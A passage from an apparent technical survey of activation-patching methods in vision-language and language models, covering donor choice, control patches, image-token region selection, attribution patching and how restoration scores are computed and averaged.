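With six pairs, one changed answer moves the recovery rate by 17 percentage points. All five models benefit from matched donors at early layers, but the smaller groups have too few pairs to compare precisely where the benefit ends.

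### Predicting a third answer

An experimenter can detect an answer transplant by choosing a donor whose own answer differs from the one the patch should produce. He and Wu (2026) did this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, using a small language model made of modules that exchange messages. The model is asked "Where is the football?" One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is.

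In an experiment by He and Wu, the receiver's input gives the football to Jeff, who is in the room, and places Bill in the hospital. The donor's input gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen. They copied the donor's message about who holds the football into the receiver. If the message has no effect, the model should answer "room". If it contains the donor's finished answer, the model should answer "kitchen". If it contains only the fact that Bill has the football, the model has to look up Bill's location in the receiver's input and should answer "hospital".

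In an ordinary patch with two possible answers, the last two cases look the same. He and Wu first tried their test on networks they had built either to pass on a finished answer or to combine facts, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. Their four main trained models gave the combined answer 97% of the time after the patch, compared with 0.4% without it. They also found two models that differed only in their training data, one of which passed on a finished answer while the other combined facts. Measuring accuracy, cutting off the messages and running a standard patch all gave the same results for both models.

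*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) used a related design in text models. The predicted answer combined the donor's inference with the receiver's label words, and the researchers chose only donor-receiver pairs in which this answer differed from the receiver's original answer.

### Two donors for one chart

Niu and colleagues applied the idea to sets of four charts that combine two bar heights with two axis scales. Suppose the first chart's value *v* is 20 and one axis step *s* is 5.

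| Chart | Bar | Axis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Original height | Original scale | *v* = 20 |
| Geometry donor | One step taller | Original scale | *v* + *s* = 25 |
| Scale donor | Original height | Numbers doubled | 2*v* = 40 |
| Diagonal | One step taller | Numbers doubled | 2(*v* + *s*) = 50 |

The key patch copies the image tokens covering the bar from the geometry donor and those covering the axis from the scale donor. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the formal basis for this kind of patch, in which each of several non-overlapping sets of variables has its own source input. Niu and colleagues checked that the bar and axis regions shared no pixels or image tokens.

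If patching only copied one donor's answer, the model would output 25 or 40. To reach 50, it has to apply the new axis to the new height. The vision encoder didn't process a chart with both changes in either donor run, so the language model must combine them. Adding the two changes to the original answer would give 20 + 5 + 20 = 45, not 50.

Each of the four charts is the receiver in 125 of the 500 sets, so a general tendency to give larger numbers after a patch would not produce a high score. When the 50 chart is the receiver, for example, the donors' answers are 40 and 25 and the target is 20.

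Niu and colleagues compared this patch with three others. Two used a single donor, one changing only the bar and the other only the axis. The third took both regions from the same image, the diagonal chart. The researchers applied all four patches at the projected site and counted the target as chosen only if the model scored it above the other three answers in the set.

| Patch | Target in the example | Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose target | InternVL3.5-8B chose target |
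|---|---|---|---|
| Bar from geometry donor | 25 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Axis from scale donor | 40 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Bar and axis from separate donors | 50 | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Bar and axis from the diagonal | 50 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

A simple answer transplant could also produce the high single-donor results, because each target is also the donor's own answer. The diagonal chart has the same weakness, since its own answer is 50 and its bar tokens may already contain information about the doubled axis. Patching from separate donors avoids this problem, and both models still output the target in more than 90% of sets, so a simple answer transplant cannot explain most of the results.

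The restoration scores measure how far each patch moved the model's preference from the receiver's answer toward the diagonal's. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mean score was 0.803 with separate donors and 0.867 with the diagonal. For InternVL3.5-8B, it was 0.977 in both cases.

InternVL3.5-8B combined the bar and axis equally well whether or not they came from the same image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the target in 44 fewer of the 500 sets when they came from different images. Its bar tokens may carry traces of the donor's axis that conflict with the new axis. In any case, two patches obtained separately need not recreate the states of an image that contains both changes. Fujisawa (2026) makes this point in *Finite Interaction Lens* about adding the effects of two donors in Qwen3-VL-4B.

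The model had only four answers to choose from, and 45 was not among them, so the 90.8% doesn't measure how often it would have written 50 without being given options.

A simpler experiment could directly test whether the bar's tokens carry a height or a value. It would use the diagonal chart as the only donor and copy just its bar into the receiver. The model should answer 25 if it reads the new height against the receiver's axis, but 50 if the bar tokens already contain the donor's answer.

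Models don't always use an inserted fact so readily. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked models to work out how a scene would change after a series of steps. Qwen3.5-9B could report the starting state in 100 of 160 cases but failed the full task in 50 of those. Giving it the starting state in words fixed all 50 failures, but inserting information about the state into its activations did not reproduce this benefit at the sites they tested. A model may still have the fact when such a patch fails, because other sites might work or the inserted state might not suit its new context.

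### Controls for a donor experiment

Patching can raise a restoration score without adding any useful information. Suppose the clean run scores the answer 20 four points above 25, and the corrupted run scores it four points below. A patch that wipes out the model's information about the bar could leave the two answers tied, which is halfway between the two runs and gives a restoration score of 0.5. Control patches show how much of a score comes from this kind of damage.

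| Control | What the experimenter does | What it helps exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Copies the receiver's own states back into it | Errors in the patching code |
| Unused site | Patches states that nothing later reads | Side effects of the patching process |
| Random state | Inserts random vectors with the same norm (length) as the donor's | An effect of any disturbance of that size |
| Mismatched donor | Copies the same positions from an unrelated clean run | An effect of replacing the states with any realistic ones |
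| Other positions | Copies an equal number of tokens from elsewhere in the matched donor | An effect of the amount replaced or the donor's general context |
| Third-answer donor | Chooses inputs whose combined answer differs from every donor's answer | An answer transplant |

A self-patch should leave the answer and its probability unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that an even simpler check, running the patching procedure without replacing anything, reproduced the original probability exactly. He and Wu used a self-patch and also patched the last message in their model, which no module reads. In a vision-language model, patching the image tokens after the final layer would serve the same purpose, since the answer comes from the prompt's last position.

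Random vectors are a weak control on their own because, like noise in the input, they could disrupt the model more than any real state would. A matched donor might therefore do better than random vectors only because its states are realistic. A mismatched donor is a stricter control because its states also come from a normal run.

However, a mismatched donor can pull the model towards its own answer. If the unrelated chart also shows a bar at 20, patching from it could restore the clean answer by transplanting it. If its bar is at 25, it could reinforce the corrupted answer and make the matched donor look better by comparison. It is safer to choose a chart with a different answer, such as 35, and to report both donors' scores as well as the difference. Reinforcing the corrupted answer doesn't affect the contrast that Dai and colleagues measured, because every receiver had already failed and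 a mismatched donor could not lower its score further.

The comparison also depends on what the mismatched donor shares with the matched one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a language-model experiment whose control donor follows the same rule as the matched donor but uses different, randomly chosen tokens. If this donor still restores the answer, the patched states must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens, such as the rule. The experiment also patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads outside the suspected circuit. In the chart example, a similar control could keep the bar height and change the colours and labels, but a donor that also changed the height would test something else.

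Controls at other positions work best when they resemble the positions under study. In their legend experiments, Niu and colleagues compared the queried bars with bars in another category, and the series name in the question with the category name. An empty corner of the chart would have been a weaker control, because its tokens may hold little that could affect any answer.

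## Selecting the image tokens that belong to a region

To patch the top of a bar, an experimenter needs a list of the image tokens that cover it. The tokens lie on a fixed grid that rarely lines up with the bar's edges, so the list nearly always includes some of the surroundings. Different rules for choosing the tokens can give quite different restoration scores.

### From pixels to positions

Qwen2.5-VL-7B divides a 1,344-pixel chart into 96 by 96 patches, which become a 48 by 48 grid of image tokens. Niu and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-8B the same charts at 448 pixels. Its 14-pixel patches form a 32 by 32 grid, which is merged two by two into 16 by 16 tokens. In both models, a token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the input image. But InternVL's input is a third as wide and a third as tall, so each of its tokens covers nine times as much of the chart.

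If *x* and *y* count pixels from the top left corner, the token that covers a pixel is in column ⌊*x*/28⌋ and row ⌊*y*/28⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The tokens enter the prompt row by row, so in Qwen the token's place among the image tokens, counting from zero, is

$$t = 48\left\lfloor \frac{y}{28} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{x}{28} \right\rfloor$$

For InternVL, the value is 16 instead of 48. The experimenter then adds the position where the image starts in the prompt. Bhutani and colleagues used the model's image-token marker to locate the image tokens instead of assuming a fixed range.

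A region usually touches many cells of the grid, some only at the edge. Niu and colleagues use the any-overlap rule, which selects every token whose cell contains at least one pixel of the region. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) and *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) apply the same rule to the outlines of objects in photographs.

Suppose a bar grows by one axis step, which changes a band 80 pixels wide and 120 pixels high, from *x* = 600 to 679 and from *y* = 500 to 619. In Qwen, the band touches columns 21 to 24 and rows 17 to 22, so the rule selects 24 tokens, whose cells cover about twice the band's area. In InternVL, the band touches two columns and three rows, so the rule selects six tokens, whose cells cover more than four times the band's area.

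The averages from the real charts are similar. In Qwen's version, the changed band covers 0.58% of the chart, an area of about 13 tokens, but the rule selects 21.8. In InternVL's version, the band covers an area of 1.7 tokens and the rule selects 5.3, so roughly two-thirds of the area that an InternVL patch replaces is outside the band.

A stricter rule that required the band to fill at least half of a cell would reduce the 24 tokens in the example to 12, but it would drop rows 17 and 22. These rows contain the top edges of the taller and shorter bars, respectively, and the model has to locate those edges.

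Niu and colleagues also tried a coarser mapping in Qwen. They divided the 48 by 48 grid into fixed blocks of three by three tokens and patched every block containing a token that the any-overlap rule selected. For the example band, this means patching 54 tokens. The blocks form a 16 by 16 grid, so each covers the same part of the chart as one InternVL token. The mapping therefore roughly tests how InternVL's coarseness would affect Qwen's results, although Niu and colleagues present it only as a check on sensitivity to token boundaries.

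The expansion raised Qwen's mean restoration score at the projected site for every kind of chart edit. The gain was 0.175 for the axis, 0.129 for the changed band of the bar, 0.067 for the category labels and 0.013 for the legend, which was already close to full restoration. The number of added tokens doesn't explain these differences, since the category labels had 2.6 times as many tokens as before and still gained less than the axis. Some of the information about the scale may be in tokens just outside those that cover the tick labels.

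InternVL3.5 can split larger images into several tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole image, so one object appears in two sets of tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked the model for an object's bounding box and replaced the object's tokens with an average image vector. The model's localisation score was 72.6% before any replacement. It fell by 36.4 percentage points when they replaced only the thumbnail tokens, by 9.7 when they replaced only the tile tokens, and by 61.4 when they replaced both. A patch that covers only one set leaves the model with usable information about the object in the other.

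### The changed band and the unchanged body

In their bar-height experiment, Niu and colleagues patched three regions in the same 500 pairs of charts: the band at the top, which belongs to the bar in only one of the two charts; the body, which belongs to the bar in both and looks the same; and the whole bar, which is the band and the body together. Each patch copies states from the original chart into the edited one at the projected site.

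| Setting | Tokens in band | Tokens in body | Restoration, band | Restoration, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, any-overlap | 21.8 | 53.2 | 0.783 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3 by 3 blocks | 47.0 | 97.6 | 0.912 | 0.420 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, any-overlap | 5.3 | 11.1 | 0.936 | 0.490 |

The band restores about twice as much as the body with about half as many tokens. It also scores higher than the body in 95–98% of queries, depending on the setting.

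Patching more tokens inserts more of the clean run, so a region can score higher just because it is larger. Here the body is usually the larger region and scores lower on average than the band, but in some pairs the bar is so short that the body has fewer tokens. Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs in which the band had no more tokens than the body. The gap between the two scores fell only slightly, from 0.455 to 0.449 in Qwen with the any-overlap rule, from 0.492 to 0.480 with blocks, and from 0.445 to 0.438 in InternVL.

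The two models' scores are less similar on individual charts. Across the 500 queries, the correlation between them was only 0.365 for the band and 0.203 for the body. Patching a local region may easily recover a chart's answer in one model but work poorly in the other, perhaps because the bar falls differently on the two models' grids.

A score of 0.783 does not mean that the band holds 78% of the information about the bar's height, because the scores for the parts do not add up to the score for the whole bar. With 3 by 3 blocks, the band scores 0.912 and the body 0.420, which add up to 1.332, but patching the whole bar scores only 0.950. The sums are 1.111 for Qwen with the any-overlap rule and 1.426 for InternVL, both more than full recovery.

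Part of the excess comes from counting some tokens twice. In the example, row 22 contains the bottom four pixel rows of the band and the top of the body, so the any-overlap rule puts its tokens in both sets. The two regions can also supply overlapping information, in which case patching the second adds little after the first. A restoration score measures the effect of patching in one set of states alone, so the scores can't be read as each region's share of the answer.

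### Why an unchanged region restores anything

The pixels of the body are the same in both charts, yet patching it closes between a third and a half of the gap. The shared tokens on the boundary could explain this, because they cover some changed pixels and so carry direct evidence of the bar's height, even though the rule counts them as part of the body. Larger tokens cover more of the changed band. Consistent with this explanation, the body scores higher with Qwen's blocks and InternVL's large tokens than with Qwen's ordinary tokens.

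Another explanation is that the vision encoder mixes information between image tokens, so a token halfway down the bar may contain information about where the bar ends. Niu and colleagues patched only after the encoder and connector had finished, so they did not measure the mixing that may have caused the restoration.

Another patch could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenter would take the body's tokens, drop any that touch a changed pixel, and patch the rest at the projected site. The remaining tokens cover pixels that are identical in the two charts, and the language model hasn't yet processed these tokens, so any restoration would have to come from mixing in the encoder.

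A region's image tokens can carry information about the rest of the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A. Copying a middle-layer state of A from the two-object run into the one-object run changes the model's count from 1 to 2. Object A is the same in both images, so its state must also carry information about how many objects the image contains.

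*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests patching at different layers of three models' vision encoders, using synthetic scatter plots. Before the first attention layer, patching the tokens at the data points changed the answer as intended in 100% of cases. This is bound to happen because patching at that stage amounts to replacing the data points in the image. In deeper layers, the information needed for the task became increasingly spread across tokens.

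How far information spreads seems to depend on the question. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), information about the order of objects extends into the background. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B, changing the order of the squares in a scene required patching the whole strip of the image around them, not just the tokens on the squares.

Information about an object's identity stays closer to the image tokens that cover the object. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied photographs in which a small object filled about 2–4% of the picture. They kept 4,318 images in which the model recognised the object but failed to when noise covered it, to exclude cases where it could guess the object from the scene. They then replaced selected image tokens with an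 average vector computed from 50,000 other images. The table gives the share of correct identifications that LLaVA-1.5 lost in three tests.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and tokens up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
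| Tokens with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Neo and colleagues conclude that the information is highly localised, and the comparison with random tokens supports this. But "local" here means in or next to the object. The object's own tokens account for less than half of the loss measured when neighbouring tokens are included, and the drop of more than 70% in their summary includes those neighbours. For an object this small, including them nearly triples the number of tokens.

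Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the result can depend on whether the outermost ring of an object's tokens is replaced. When they replaced all the object's tokens except that ring, InternVL3.5's localisation score hardly changed, from 72.6% to 72.4%. Replacing the ring as well cut the score to 11.3%. The edge tokens were evidently enough for the model to locate the object. An experimenter who drew the outline one token too tight would wrongly conclude that the object's tokens barely matter.

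They also copied tokens from inside an object into the positions around it. The models' predicted boxes grew to match, even though the added tokens were in a jumbled order. Models may therefore infer an object's extent partly from which positions hold tokens that resemble it. If they process bars similarly, the height they infer for a bar would depend on where the bar-like tokens stop. That would explain why patching the band restores so much more than patching the body, but the scores don't depend on this explanation.

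These two studies removed information from normal runs, whereas Niu and colleagues restored it to altered ones. A token can be unnecessary when the rest of the run is intact but still be useful in a run that lacks the information. The removal results can therefore help in deciding where to place a region, but they don't predict its restoration score.

### Ranking tokens instead of drawing a region

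It is often unclear which region of a photograph an answer depends on. In a study of degraded photographs, Bhutani and colleagues ranked the image tokens by their estimated effect on the answer and restored the top ones, wherever they were in the image.

This part of the study covers five models and 591 multiple-choice questions about 149 images. The questions concern, for example, the mood of an image, the relation between two people or the position of an object. Bhutani and colleagues degraded the images with blur, noise, low light, JPEG compression and reduced resolution. When a model answered a question correctly for the clean image but not for the degraded one, they copied token vectors from the clean run into the degraded run and counted a repair only if this restored the correct answer.

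Trying every token separately would take hundreds of runs per image. Bhutani and colleagues instead estimated each token's effect with a gradient, an approximation known as attribution patching. The score for token *i* is

$$r_i = \left\langle h_i^{c} - h_i^{d},\; \nabla_{h_i^{d}} \log p(a_c \mid x_d, q) \right\rangle$$

Here *h* is the token's vector in the clean run (*c*) or the degraded run (*d*), *x*<sub>d</sub> is the degraded image, *q* is the question and *a*<sub>c</sub> is the model's answer to the clean image. The gradient on the right shows how small changes to the vector would affect the log-probability of that answer. The angle brackets denote the dot product of this gradient and the change a patch would make to the vector. A token ranks high if the patch would change its vector substantially in a direction that makes the clean answer more likely.

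They restored the top 1, 4, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens, then all of them. They also tested some sizes in between when comparing with other rankings. To summarise the results, they defined *k*<sub>50</sub> as the smallest number of tokens that repairs half as many answers as restoring every token does. Suppose a full patch repairs 80 answers, the top 4 tokens repair 30 and the top 16 repair 50. Half of 80 is 40, which is midway between 30 and 50, so *k*<sub>50</sub> is 10, midway between 4 and 16.

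The table compares this ranking with three alternatives. One ranks tokens by the length of the gradient alone, one by the length of the change between the two vectors alone, and the third is the median of ten random orders. All columns except the last refer to tokens inside the vision encoder.

| Model | Full score | Gradient length | Size of change | Random order | Full score, after connector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
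| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.6 | 25.3 | 199.2 | 126.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.2 | 11.1 | half not reached | 150.6 | 3.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.4 | 45.2 | 99.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6 | 14.8 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 |

Restoring between 12 and 23 well-chosen encoder tokens achieves half the effect of restoring the full set, while restoring tokens in random order takes four to fifteen times as many. Ranking tokens by gradient length alone works slightly better than using the full score in Qwen2-VL and clearly better in Qwen3.5. Ranking them only by the size of the change works poorly. In LLaVA, restoring the most altered tokens first took more tokens than restoring them at random, so the tokens whose vectors change most are often not the ones that cause the error.

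After the connector, ranking tokens by the full score worked best in every model, and fewer than six tokens were enough in three of them. Those three models merge four patches into each image token, and a quarter of their encoder counts would be 3.1, 3.4 and 5.7, close to the observed 3.6, 3.5 and 5.4. The lower counts therefore don't necessarily mean that the information had become more concentrated. LLaVA doesn't merge patches, and its count fell only from 14.6 to 11.2.

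Gemma 4 12B, the model without a vision encoder, was harder to repair with a few tokens. Repair took 74 ranked tokens at the point where the image enters the model. At the first language-model layer where repair worked well, it took 22.2 ranked tokens, compared with 53.1 in random order. Bhutani and colleagues suggest that Gemma's first layers may do some of what an encoder does, but they tested only one model without an encoder.

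The encoder counts were similar when Bhutani and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly they moved the model away from its wrong answer instead of using the clean answer (13–26 compared with 11–23 in the same analysis). This suggests that the counts do not result simply from selecting tokens that push towards the correct option, which is the clean answer in all these cases. The top-ranked tokens also do not seem to be mainly register tokens, which are background tokens with unusually long vectors that can store information about the whole image. The 16 highest-ranked tokens overlapped with the 16 with the longest vectors only slightly more than expected by chance.

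The small counts apply to a selected group of failures. Restoring every token repaired only 14–20% of all combinations of image and degradation in the four models with encoders, because in most of the rest the model was right despite the damage or wrong even without it. Restoring the top 16 tokens repaired 4–8% of all combinations. In 25 of 320 curves, restoring more tokens repaired fewer answers at some point. *k*<sub>50</sub> is therefore best read as the size of a set that was sufficient, since a smaller one might exist.

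A ranking also doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. Bhutani and colleagues mark the top tokens in four blurred photographs but warn that these examples are not evidence that the tokens follow object outlines. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found that the tokens with the strongest causal effects often lie outside the object in question, in several models and with several kinds of corruption. Drawing a region in advance lets the experimenter test a specific claim about the image, though the region can be wrong. Ranking selects a new set of tokens for each input, so the experimenter still has to find out what the tokens in that set have in common.

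### One patch in a blank image

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) measures each position's effect by actually patching it. The method, CAAP, applies to image classifiers. It takes the states at one position from the run on a photograph, inserts them into a run on a blank image, and records the score for the class of interest. Repeating this for every position gives a map of how each part of the photograph affects that score.

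The blank run contains nothing else that could identify the class, so CAAP tests how much evidence a position provides on its own. Removing patches one at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places. If several patches show a dog's fur, removing any one of them may change little because the others remain, but each can score highly in a blank image. *k*<sub>50</sub> measures how many patches the model needs together, which CAAP doesn't show.

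Izadi and colleagues got their worst results when they inserted only a single position and better results when they included its neighbours, so by default they insert a 3 by 3 square centred on that position. Changing the colour of the blank image or filling it with noise made little difference.

The choice of layers mattered more. CAAP inserts the photograph's states at every layer from the first to about two-thirds of the way through the network. Up to the middle layers, image patches on an object increasingly attend to other patches on the same object, which gathers evidence about its class. After that, they attend more to the background. Inserting states into the last layers as well makes the maps less reliable.

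On ImageNet photographs, the highest-scoring position fell on the labelled object in 73% of images for one standard vision transformer, 74% for CLIP and 83% for DeiT3. All three rates were higher than those of the ten older methods in the comparison. For DINOv2, the rate was only 41%, and two older methods did slightly better.

A CAAP map scores the model's internal states rather than pixels, even when it matches the object well. By two-thirds of the way through the network, the vector at a dog's ear may include information from the rest of the dog, and CAAP attributes all of it to the ear. Izadi and colleagues also note that placing a few real states in a blank image gives the later layers an unusual input, although this did not seem to hurt performance. They leave open how to extend the method to models that generate text from images, where the question asked would also affect which positions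 matter.

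## Computing and normalising the restoration score

Many patches shift a model's preference without changing its answer. For example, the model might still answer 25 after a patch, but with much lower confidence. The restoration score measures how far the preference moved, as a share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Its value depends on how the experimenter scores an answer, what they divide by and how they average, so the same patch can receive different scores in two studies.

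### The margin

The calculation starts with the margin, the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted answer. For a run *x*, it is

$$M_x = S_x(a_{\text{clean}}) - S_x(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

where *S*<sub>x</sub>(*a*) is the log-probability of answer *a* in that run. In the two-chart example, this is the score for 20 minus the score for 25. The order stays the same in all three runs, so the margin is normally positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. A margin of 1 means that 20 is about 2.7 times as probable as 25.

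When each answer is a single token, the margin equals the difference between the two answers' logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so subtraction cancels that term. It also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. Zhang and Nanda give the example of an attention head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose the right one, and it doesn't change the logit difference.

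Numbers with several tokens need more care. Suppose a model writes each digit as a separate token. Both 20 and 25 begin with 2, so a margin computed from the first token is zero in every run, whatever the patch does. Niu and colleagues therefore score the complete answer:

$$S_x(a) = \log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that run *x* gives to token *t* after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The technique is called teacher forcing because the experimenter supplies the answer's tokens instead of letting the model generate its own. To score the answer 20, the experimenter reads the probability of 2 after the prompt, then the probability of 0 after that 2. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is log(0.72), or −0.33. If 5 has a probability of 0.1 after the 2, the score for 25 is log(0.09), or −2.41.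 The margin of 2.08 comes entirely from the second digit.

One answer can also be the beginning of another, as 2 is the beginning of 25. Without a marker for the end of the answer, the score for 2 would include the probability of every number that starts with 2. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this by including the end-of-sequence token in each answer's score.

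Other experimenters choose answers that differ in their first token. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* asks models to reply "front" or "back", because "in front of" and "behind" take several tokens. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) supplies the opening words "I became slightly" and compares the first tokens of "safer" and "riskier". Salazar and colleagues use the first token of an object's name, such as "baseball bat", to represent the whole name. This works as long as no other likely answer starts with the same token.

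### From margins to a score

A patch changes the margin by *M*<sub>patched</sub> − *M*<sub>corrupted</sub>. Turning the corrupted run into the clean run would change it by *M*<sub>clean</sub> − *M*<sub>corrupted</sub>. The restoration score is the first change divided by the second:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the patch has no effect, the numerator is zero and so is *R*. If the patched run has the same margin as the clean run, *R* is 1. A negative score means the patch shifted the margin further towards 25. A score above 1 means the margin in favour of 20 is larger in the patched run than in the clean run.

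Neither result is necessarily an error. Some components normally work against the right answer, so restoring one of them alone can move the margin further from its clean value. In *Projective Steering*, the average scores of single heads in Gemma3-4B ranged from −0.28 to 1.0. A patch could overshoot the clean value if it restored the states that favour 20 but not those that usually weaken this preference.

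Adding the same number to all three margins leaves *R* unchanged, because each subtraction cancels it. Multiplying all three by the same positive number also leaves *R* unchanged, which makes it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales. Because adding a number can change the sign of the patched margin without changing *R*, *R* alone is not enough to determine which answer the model prefers.

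### The same score with different answers

If the clean and corrupted answers are the only two candidates, the probability of the clean answer is 1/(1 + e<sup>−M</sup>), where M is the margin. An experimenter can compute the restoration score from either margins or probabilities. The table shows both scores for two pairs of charts.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
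| Pair A, margin | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pair A, probability of clean answer | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| Pair B, margin | 2 | −8 | −3 | 0.50 |
| Pair B, probability of clean answer | 0.881 | 0.0003 | 0.047 | 0.05 |

In both pairs, the patch raises the margin by 5 out of a possible 10, so the margin-based score is 0.5. But only pair A switches to the clean answer. Each of pair B's margins is 4 lower than pair A's, so its patched margin is −3 instead of 1.

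The score needed to change the answer follows from setting the patched margin to zero:

$$R^{*} = \frac{-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For pair A, this threshold is 4/10, or 0.4, and the patch exceeds it. For pair B, it is 8/10, or 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 only when the clean and corrupted margins are equally far from zero.

The probability-based scores differ because probabilities change fastest near a tie. Raising a margin from −1 to 1 adds 46 percentage points to the probability of the clean answer, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 1.5. Pair A's patch moves the margin across the range near zero, while pair B's patch doesn't reach that range.

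Heimersheim and Nanda consider the logit difference closer than probability to how these models work. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits depend roughly linearly on the sum. A component can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference, but how much probability it adds depends on what the other components contribute. This is a good reason to use the logit difference when comparing components, though it matters less when the question is what the model will answer.

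### Small gaps and averages

A third pair, C, has margins of 0.3 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The patch adds only 0.6, but the gap between the clean and corrupted margins is 0.2, so *R* is 3. The model hardly distinguished between the two charts, and dividing by such a small gap turns a minor change into the largest score of the three.

The usual selection test would exclude pair C, because its corrupted run already scores the clean answer higher. But the test doesn't exclude small gaps. A pair with clean, corrupted and patched margins of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5 would pass, since the model scores the correct answer higher in each unpatched run, and would also give a score of 3. Niu and colleagues report that none of their gaps was below 0.000001. That rules out division by zero, but a gap of 0.01 would still be small enough to distort an average. An experimenter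 could guard against this by setting a larger minimum before running any patches and reporting how many pairs it removes.

How much one such pair matters depends on the method of averaging. Suppose an experiment has nine pairs with a gap of 10 and a gain of 5, plus pair C. The mean of the ratios is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.5 + 3}{10} = 0.75$$

The ratio of the sums divides the total gain by the total gap:

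$$\frac{9 \times 5 + 0.6}{9 \times 10 + 0.2} = \frac{45.6}{90.2} \approx 0.51$$

Pair C raises the mean of the ratios by half but barely affects the ratio of the sums. The median of the ten scores is 0.5.

The ratio of the sums has its own weakness, because it weights each pair in proportion to its gap. Suppose a patch fully restores nine pairs with a gap of 2 and does nothing for one pair with a gap of 30. The mean of the ratios is 0.9, while the ratio of the sums is 18/48, or 0.375. The mean describes the typical pair better here, because the ratio of the sums mostly reflects the pair the model was most confident about.

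Niu and colleagues average the scores of individual queries, and *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* averages ratios over 500 pairs and both directions of patching. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* instead divides one mean gain by another.

Comparing the median with the mean can show whether a few pairs are skewing the average. Niu and colleagues divided the score for the changed band at the top of a bar by the score for the whole bar. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the any-overlap rule, the mean of these ratios was 0.857 and the median was 0.944. The band therefore captured nearly the whole effect in a typical chart, and a minority of charts with low ratios reduced the mean.

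Neither way of averaging helps if the model cannot do the task. *Projective Steering* uses a ratio of means to measure how much of a model's normal logit difference remains after heads are removed. On two sets of questions about which object is in front, Gemma3-4B performed at chance, so the denominator was small even after averaging. The resulting curves were noisy and unlike those for the other tasks.

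*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division in its main results. It studies text models that judge whether two passages have the same author, and some of its scoring functions produce values so close together that tiny changes give enormous recovery percentages. It therefore reports how often the patched model ranks the matching passage above the non-matching one, where chance is 0.5. This measure is stable, but it does not capture shifts in score that leave the ranking unchanged.

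### Other ways to measure the effect

The table shows five measures for pairs A, B and C. The values for the fourth are based on an assumed reference patch that closes 80% of the gap.

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin gain divided by the gap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | Whether the answer changed |
| Gain in the clean answer's probability divided by the gap | 0.73 | 0.05 | 2.90 | Large shifts far from a tie |
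| Margin gain without division | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | How much change was possible |
| Margin gain divided by that of a reference patch | 0.63 | 0.63 | 3.75 | How far the reference falls short of the clean run |
| Whether the patch changes the answer to the clean one | Yes | No | No | Any shift that doesn't change the answer |

A patch that only damages the model can raise the margin by making the corrupted answer less probable. Suppose pair A's patch leaves 20 and 25 with a probability of 0.1% each and the rest on other words. The margin rises from −4 to 0, which gives a score of 0.4, even though the probability of 20 has fallen from 1.8% to 0.1%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately for this reason. The probability-based score would reveal the damage because it would be slightly negative.

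Probability may instead miss components that work against the clean answer, because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching a head known to oppose that name lowered its probability by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads, although the head did stand out when they used the logit difference. When they replaced all the names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability missed both opposing heads.

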